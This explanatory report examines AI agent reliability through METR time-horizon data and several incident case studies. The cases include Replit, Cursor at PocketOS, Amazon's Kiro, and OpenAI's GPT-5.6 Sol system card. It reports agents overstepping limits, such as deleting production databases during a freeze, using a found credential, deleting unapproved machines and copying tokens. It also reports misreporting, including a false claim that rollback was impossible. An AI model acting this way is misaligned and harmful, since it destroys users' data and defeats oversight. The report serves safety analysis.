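The 17 seconds in the table is an extrapolation, not a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. The result would depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks in the set.

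Broken tasks alone can make a 99% horizon impossible to measure. If the grading program rejects correct answers in 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. The same fault would hardly affect a 50% horizon. Even with flawless tasks, ruling out a 1% failure rate would take about 300 runs without a failure, and the result would apply to only one range of task lengths.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but a horizon that grows at a similar rate can still be very short. If the illustrative agent's 99% horizon started at 17 seconds and doubled every four months, it would take more than two and a half years to reach one hour. Many of the commands an agent runs on a developer's machine have to go right far more than 99% of the time.

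### The record from 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds. By late 2025 the strongest models could complete most of METR's tasks, so few of the tasks were still useful for comparing them.

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because a description was confusing, the grading had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It had measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

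The table below gives the January estimates for five models and the later one for Opus 4.6. The ranges are confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
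| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The revision raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon, previously 2 hours 18 minutes, by 55%. It also cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

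In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, since the task suite was nearly saturated. But the result still undermined Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, because the best model had reached about half that within weeks.

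In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so very few tasks constrain the curve at the top of the range.

METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A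 40-hour work week would be at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

The wide intervals in the table come mainly from the small number of tasks. METR reviewed its method in March 2026 and found that the choice of tasks can change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving those out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

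Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite, on which the model did unusually well. In these machine learning tasks, the agent tries to improve a result as far as it can. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores apparently legitimate. Even so, a few tasks that suit one model can add hours to its horizon.

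Because of the shape of METR's curve, a model's headline number could fall even as the model became more dependable on short tasks. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy. Under METR's formula, such failures are almost impossible, so fitting the curve to them flattens all of it. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon, where the change matters more to anyone who cares about reliability, almost doubled to more than two hours.

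Fitting other plausible curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human completion times are also noisy. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, so the noise probably inflates the strongest models' horizons. When METR tried to correct for this, those horizons fell by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

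The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of an hour fell within this easier range.

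The growth rate of time horizons is more robust than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the time between doublings.

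### Work that passes the tests

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. In its original research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, it found that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human project maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to violations of their projects' conventions.

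Passing tests may show that a function returns the right number, but usually not that the next developer will understand it or that it belongs in that file. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, an agent working at its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) would produce acceptable changes only 40% of the time. The rejected work may still be useful, since maintainers also send back human contributors' code and a breach of convention may take only minutes to fix. But someone has to read the code to find the breach, and a user who lets an agent merge its own changes once the tests pass skips that review.

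METR's November update moved further away from tasks that a program can grade. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article links the weakness to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

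How much this matters in daily work is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. METR had not measured the models involved, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

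Those figures are a useful caution to anyone who expects an agent to do a day's work unchecked. But an 80% horizon on everyday requests can understate what the models can do, because some of those requests are impossible, such as the unsupported deployment that Devin spent a day attempting. Naam addresses this problem in answering critics. If 15% of requests were impossible whatever their length, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For the illustrative agent with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6, that change alone would cut the 80% horizon from one hour to about six minutes.

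The user still experiences those failures, whatever their cause. A horizon of a few minutes on real requests and a horizon of many hours on clean tasks can both be correct. The first is the better guide for someone who plans to type a request and leave the agent unsupervised, and the second for someone who has written a clear specification and has good tests.

### What happens when an agent repeats a task

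A time horizon does not show how consistent an agent is from one run to the next. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. When a user picks a task at random and runs it five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is then about 34%. It would be only 3% if the agent had an even chance on every task.

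Under these assumptions, one success therefore raises the chance that the next run of the same task succeeds from 50% to 83%. This helps a company that wants an agent to repeat a nightly job, but one success is little evidence about jobs that only look similar. Answer.AI's testers made the mistake of generalizing between such jobs when they tested Devin.

Five attempts give only about a 66% chance of at least one success, because the agent always fails a third of the tasks. The user also needs a good test, or their own judgement, to identify which attempt succeeded. An agent with unrestricted access could do damage on each further attempt.

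GPT-5 may also be less dependable than it looks on the third of tasks where it never failed. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass all six runs 53% of the time. Six runs are enough to separate tasks an agent can usually do from those it usually can't, but too few to show that it almost never fails.

Models also sometimes fail tasks that are trivial for them. In one of its alternative curves, METR capped the success rate at 99.5% for even the easiest tasks, partly because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. At that rate, an agent that must get 200 trivial steps right in a row would succeed only about 37% of the time if it never corrected an error. Agents do correct many of their errors, which is one reason they can work by running a command and checking the result, but a deleted file without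 a backup is harder to correct than a failed test.

### Comparing agents with people who also fail

Measuring agents at a fixed success rate can make them look worse compared with people than they are. Human experts also fail more often as tasks get longer, and nobody would expect a contractor to complete 80% of unfamiliar month-long projects without help. METR's human testers sometimes gave up, ran out of time or submitted wrong answers, but METR bases a task's length only on the successful attempts. If most people failed a task and one finished it in two hours, it may be recorded as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the agents' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

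One alternative is to fit the same kind of curve to the human testers and look for the task length at which the agent stops being more reliable than they are. If the agent has horizon h₁ and steepness β₁, and the humans have h₂ and β₂, the two curves cross at the length t for which

ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

This answers the more natural question of whether to give a job to an agent or a person. But the denominator is the difference between two uncertain numbers, and when it is small, a slight error in either number can change the answer greatly. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.8, and humans have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. The curves cross at 4.7 hours if the humans' β is 0.6, at 15 hours if it is 0.7, and at about 150 hours if it is 0.75. If it is 0.8, they never cross, and the agent would be better than people at tasks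 of any length.

METR's data also don't show precisely how steeply human success rates fall as tasks get longer. The testers were contractors who did not know the code, had no colleagues to ask and could give up on a dull task without losing a job. People with more at stake would probably succeed more often on the longest tasks, which would flatten the human curve and lower the task length at which people start to outperform the agent. Even for an agent that seemed to outperform people at every length, a modest improvement in the human results could put that crossing point at a few hours.

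Weak human results are a good reason to distrust claims that agents have passed human reliability. They matter less for the fixed-rate horizons, where human results affect only the estimated lengths of the tasks. Fixed-rate horizons are also more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because a wrong change to a customer database does the same damage whether or not a human contractor would have made it too.

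METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the error would grow with task length instead of affecting every task equally. That could change even the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

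## Two deleted production databases, at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Both customers believed for a time that much of their data was gone, but they got it back.

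Replit had given its agent write access to the live data, and the Cursor agent at PocketOS found a working credential in a file. Neither deletion involved a hacker. The host's systems carried out both commands because they came with valid permissions.

### Nine days of building with Replit

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, and is not a developer. He was trying out vibe coding, in which the user describes the software in ordinary language and a model writes the code. According to SaaStr, he spent more than 100 hours on it over nine days. The application was a front end for a database of business contacts, and Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

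Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin was already complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. He had the agent write an apology email, and found falsehoods or half-truths in that too.

Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze". Software teams use a freeze to stop all changes to a system, often before a release. His instructions to the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capitals and reports that the agent kept changing code during freezes.

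On the ninth day, Lemkin came back to the project and found the records gone. The agent had run a query that returned nothing, and had then run commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies from the live database. Lemkin published parts of his exchange with the agent on X on 18 July 2025.

The agent then falsely told him that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself, Fortune reported. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and listed database changes among the things it reverses. SaaStr blames the error partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. If so, the agent stated its answer as fact with nothing to check it against. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged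 the claim.

The Stack, sceptical of the affair, called "production" a grand word for a project that Lemkin had built quickly to test Replit, and noted that he had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. This is a fair criticism of claims about the harm done, since few people probably depended on a nine-day-old application. It matters less to the question of permissions, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

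### Why a freeze stated in words did not hold

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The model read it with the rest of the session and generated its next command, which the harness ran. No part of the system checked the command against the freeze. The database checked whether the account had permission to delete records, and the account had it.

Lemkin could not easily have revoked that right. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. Lemkin had not realised that the platform used the same database for testing and for the live application. It also had no planning mode, so whenever he discussed the next step with the agent, it had another chance to change something.

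An enforceable freeze restricts what the agent's account can do. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Replit offers, an administrator can let an account read a table but not change it. If an agent using that account tries to delete a record, the database blocks the deletion and returns an error, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. This works only if the agent can't reach the administrator's credential, because an agent that found it could log in as the administrator and lift the restriction.

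Instructions still reduce the risk, but even a very small chance of a forbidden change at each action adds up over hundreds of actions, as trivial errors do in a long task. Repeating the warning, even eleven times, may lower that chance further but does not eliminate it.

The freeze instruction may also have dropped out of the text the model was reading, as early instructions can in a long session. The agent quoted the instruction to Lemkin afterwards, so it had access to it by then. Without the full log, nobody outside Replit can tell whether it also had access when it deleted the database.

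### What Replit changed

Masad responded on X on 20 July 2025 and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit also began separating development and production databases automatically, first in a beta that was due to reach all users within weeks. The company worked on easier restoration and a planning mode, and gave the agent access to its documentation.

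Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it does not depend on the model's behavior. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application uses the production database, while the editor, where the agent works, uses the development database. A mistake like the one in July 2025 would then destroy test data rather than production data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the agent regains write access when the user goes back to building.

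Tom's Hardware had reported that Lemkin would not trust Replit with another project, but he welcomed the changes and went on using it. In a later post, SaaStr describes ten applications he built this way and calls Replit and Claude Code "insanely capable". Lemkin's lasting advice was to be certain which data an agent can touch.

A separate test database protects the production database only if the agent working on the test copy cannot access production. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but its production database was still deleted.

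### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

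1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which kept it from going on with the task.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. A volume is a block of storage that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts.
3. To do this it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
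4. It used `curl`, a common command for sending web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway deleted the volume at once. It held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Published accounts do not make clear whether the test and live systems shared a volume or the agent picked the wrong volume.

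Reports differ slightly on the dates. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April and said the deletion happened the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates the recovery to Sunday, "the day after the initial incident", but Sunday was two days after the deletion and one day after Crane's post.

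### What PocketOS lost and got back

On Saturday, renters arrived to collect vehicles, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer firms no longer had PocketOS accounts, but the payment system kept billing them.

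Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. The two men got in touch directly on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within about half an hour. Early reports that PocketOS had lost three months of data therefore describe the situation on Saturday. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes it as apparently complete.

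Railway could do this because it keeps a second set of backups at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up any. The agent's request had triggered a cascading delete, which removes a record together with everything that belongs to it, so the customer's backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. PocketOS therefore spent a weekend manually rebuilding data that still existed. Both Lemkin and Crane had received wrong information, Lemkin from an agent and Crane from a control panel, so a customer in this position should ask a person at the host about recovery before giving up on the data.

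### What the written confessions are worth

After each deletion, the customer asked the agent to explain itself. The Replit agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score. The Cursor agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Headlines called this statement a confession, and Crane presented it as the agent's admission on the record.

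A language model produces such a reply in the same way as any other text, by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, which by then includes the command, the damage and an angry question. It has no record of why it chose the earlier command beyond the text of the session. Live Science makes a similar point, and adds that agents tend to tell users what they want to hear. Lemkin's question had already accused the agent of deleting the database without permission during a freeze.

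Both replies show signs of being poor evidence. The Replit agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had been building for only nine days. It had also been wrong about the rollback. The Cursor agent quoted a rule against destructive `git` commands, such as overwriting the shared history of a code repository, but it had sent a web request to a hosting company and had not used `git`. The request clearly went against the spirit of that rule, but Crane's statement that the agent listed the specific rules it had broken is stronger than the text supports.

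The request itself is much better evidence. Crane and Railway both published it, and they agree on which token the agent used and how Railway's system responded. Crane's post contains the command and the later explanation, but not a full log, which would also show what the model wrote before sending the request and which files it had read.

### The case against Cursor

Crane complains that Cursor advertised protections that did not work. He quotes documentation describing guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, and a company blog that recommends human approval for privileged operations. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project settings and was paying for the most capable model available. Crane stresses the choice of model because a vendor might otherwise tell him that he should have used a better one.

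He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor team member admitted to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning.

It is harder to judge how far Cursor failed at PocketOS, because Crane does not say which permission settings were on. If the agent needed approval for a `curl` command, either the prompt failed to appear or somebody approved it. If PocketOS had an allow rule for `curl`, or had switched the prompts off, Cursor ran the command as configured. Cursor did not make automatic review by a second model its recommended default until the following month. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

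Crane concludes that text given to a model is only advice, and that the protection has to be in the systems the agent connects to. The Replit case supports this. The conclusion also moves much of the responsibility from Cursor to Railway, whose failures Crane considers arguably worse.

### The case against Railway, and the token

Crane accused Railway of deleting a live volume on a single request without asking for confirmation, of storing a volume's backups inside the volume, and of issuing tokens with no limits on what they could do. He added that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new way to connect AI agents to its platform.

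Railway conceded much of this. Its web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API carried out the same request immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the API now has the 48-hour delay too, and that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The post's defence of the old behaviour is that automated deployment scripts had always relied on it. Such scripts need commands that run without a person present, but a delayed deletion meets that need and still lets users undo a mistake.

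Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope available, though Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

A narrower token might not have saved the database. The types that Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing web domains, and a company's public domains normally belong to its production system, so a token limited to production could still have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and Railway's answer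 does not resolve Crane's criticism on that point.

Cooper told ABC News that the episode was the work of a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but nobody gave the agent the token for this task. PocketOS had left it on the machine, in files the agent could read. The distinction matters when working out what an agent can do, because a list of the credentials given to this agent would have omitted the token.

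Outside critics put more of the blame on PocketOS. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs faults the company for using the agent with production-level access instead of keeping it in a test environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also points to a decision to give an agent access to production. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, another user likewise argued that customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file, but still wanted tokens with narrower scopes.

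These critics are right that PocketOS should not have kept the token where the agent could read it, and that it needed a recent copy of its data outside Railway. But Crane had not knowingly given the agent production access. He believed the token could only manage domains and that the agent was working in staging. Several changes, controlled by different companies, would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss.

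| What went wrong | Who could have changed it | Likely result of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The token was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent has no means of deleting the volume |
| The token allowed every operation | Railway | Railway refuses the deletion |
| The command ran without effective review | Cursor or PocketOS | A reviewer has a chance to stop it |
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | PocketOS has 48 hours to undo it |
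| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | PocketOS | It restores its own backup the same day |

The safeguard in the third row is the least certain, since a tired developer or an automatic reviewer may approve a request that looks routine. Those in the second and fourth rows do not depend on anyone's attention. An independent backup helps against the widest range of accidents, including those with no agent involved, but PocketOS would still have lost any changes made after the last copy.

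Railway also wants agents to use connections it designed for them. Its Model Context Protocol server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects an agent may reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An agent limited to these tools can still take a permitted action at the wrong time. An agent with a shell can also ignore the new connection and use an old token it finds on the disk, as the one at PocketOS did.

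Railway's own agent may also have deleted a user's data. In the forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, replaced the database and deleted the disk that held about 400 megabytes of backups. The account is unconfirmed, and the thread closed without a reply. If accurate, it conflicts with Abdelwahab's description of an agent that submits every destructive operation for the user's review.

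Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day, but added, "I thought we were protected."

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Large companies have the same arguments about blame. In mid-December 2025, a service in Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change it. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran.

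In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that AWS assigns to a person or program). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

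These accounts are more compatible than they appear, because an agent can choose a destructive fix and a badly configured role can let it go ahead. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that this case did not require the usual approval from a second person. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

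Amazon's main defence is that any developer tool, or an engineer typing by hand, could have caused the same problem. An engineer with the same permissions could have done so, but the defence doesn't address how often a human would decide to delete a live environment to fix it. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. GeekWire observed that other outlets had taken up the story because it raised the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent goes wrong.

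The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about whether there was a second outage. The newspaper reported an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, and quoted Amazon as saying that "in both instances, this was user error". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements can be true only if the earlier incident happened but did not affect AWS itself. Amazon had told the newspaper something similar, that the incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

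By March 2026 the dispute had extended to further outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) relays reports by CNBC and the Financial Times that an internal document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the phrase before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that even that one was caused by a user error that its systems should have contained. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment, and nothing published establishes which.

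In October 2026, the broadcaster TV4 disputed a similar story more thoroughly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent with access to a production company's server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports TV4's finding that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027. Unless the newspaper's anonymous sources produce better evidence, this case should not count as an agent's mistake.

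### Who pays for lost data

The customers bore most of the loss in both cases. A refund from Replit would cover what Lemkin had paid for the service, not the value of his time or his data. Railway restored PocketOS's database, but that did not make up for the lost weekend. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but his post cites no contract term that would oblige Cursor or Railway to pay. The car rental firms were even further removed from Cursor and Railway, since they were PocketOS's customers and may never have heard of either vendor.

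Standard terms for online software rarely help a business in this position. The vendor usually supplies the service "as is", excludes liability for lost data and profits, and caps any remaining claim at about what the customer has recently paid. Under a cap of one year's fees, a company that pays $200 a month could claim at most $2,400, however many bookings it lost.

Vendors do offer customers time to reverse a deletion. According to its documentation, Replit gives users seven days to restore a production database they have removed, after which it is unrecoverable, and advises them to back up important data first. Railway now allows 48 hours. This is worth more to most businesses than a small payment, but only if someone notices the loss in time. Someone at PocketOS noticed within minutes. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, Railway's 48 hours will run out before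 anyone returns to work on Monday.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud, and adds destroyed or corrupted data to the kinds of damage for which courts can order compensation.

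PocketOS and SaaStr could not have claimed under the directive even if they had been European companies, because only natural persons can claim and the directive covers only data "not used for professional purposes". The rule is stricter for data than for physical property, which the directive excludes only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. If a defective product ruined a freelance designer's laptop and files, and the designer used both for work and at home, the designer could claim for the laptop but not for the files.

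A person would be in a better position after losing family photographs, for example in a home-directory deletion like those that users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though a court may presume either point when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers the cost of restoring data, but under its preamble, someone who can recover the files free of charge, for instance from a backup, has not necessarily suffered a material loss. National law determines whether a court can award anything for the photographs' sentimental value.

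The hardest argument will probably be over what counts as a defect. The directive's test is the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer could point to its warnings about running an agent without permission prompts. Those warnings do not decide the question, because the preamble says that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. A manufacturer would probably raise this if the user had turned off the prompts or left a powerful token in a readable file.

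## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted home directories

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on 9 July 2026. Within a week, three developers had reported that it deleted files or data they needed, and one of them had lost almost everything on his Mac. OpenAI had publicly warned of this kind of behaviour on the day of the release.

### What OpenAI reported before the losses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, warned that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to its loose reading of instructions, which treats an action as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. The resulting "overeager" actions help with the task but go beyond what the user authorised.

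To compare the two models, OpenAI replayed its own staff's recorded coding sessions up to a certain point and had each model continue from there. Running the commands for real would have changed live systems, so another model simulated the output of each command, using the project's code and a store of past commands and results. A monitoring model then rated the severity of the agent's final turn, including its written reasoning, from 0 to 4.

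Severity level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading credentials to unapproved services. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol take any.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the replayed sessions. OpenAI saw a similar rise when it monitored staff using the model for real work. It plots the rates in a chart and describes them as low. The rates are per turn, so the rate for a whole session is higher.

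The replay was fairly realistic. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's staff are unusual users who often run the model at its highest reasoning settings. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence at those settings explains part of the rise. Instructions that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. Customers may see less of this behaviour if they give the model short tasks and more if they tell it to keep going all night.

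In one internal case, a user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees (working copies of a code project). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

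The user had approved this kind of action, but for other machines. A rule allowing the agent to delete virtual machines would also have let it delete the wrong ones, unless the rule listed the approved machines by name.

Another case resembles the deletion at PocketOS. A user had asked the agent to keep a job running, but the job could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied a file of access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them.

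OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long sessions. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in bypass mode, which people mostly choose so they don't have to watch.

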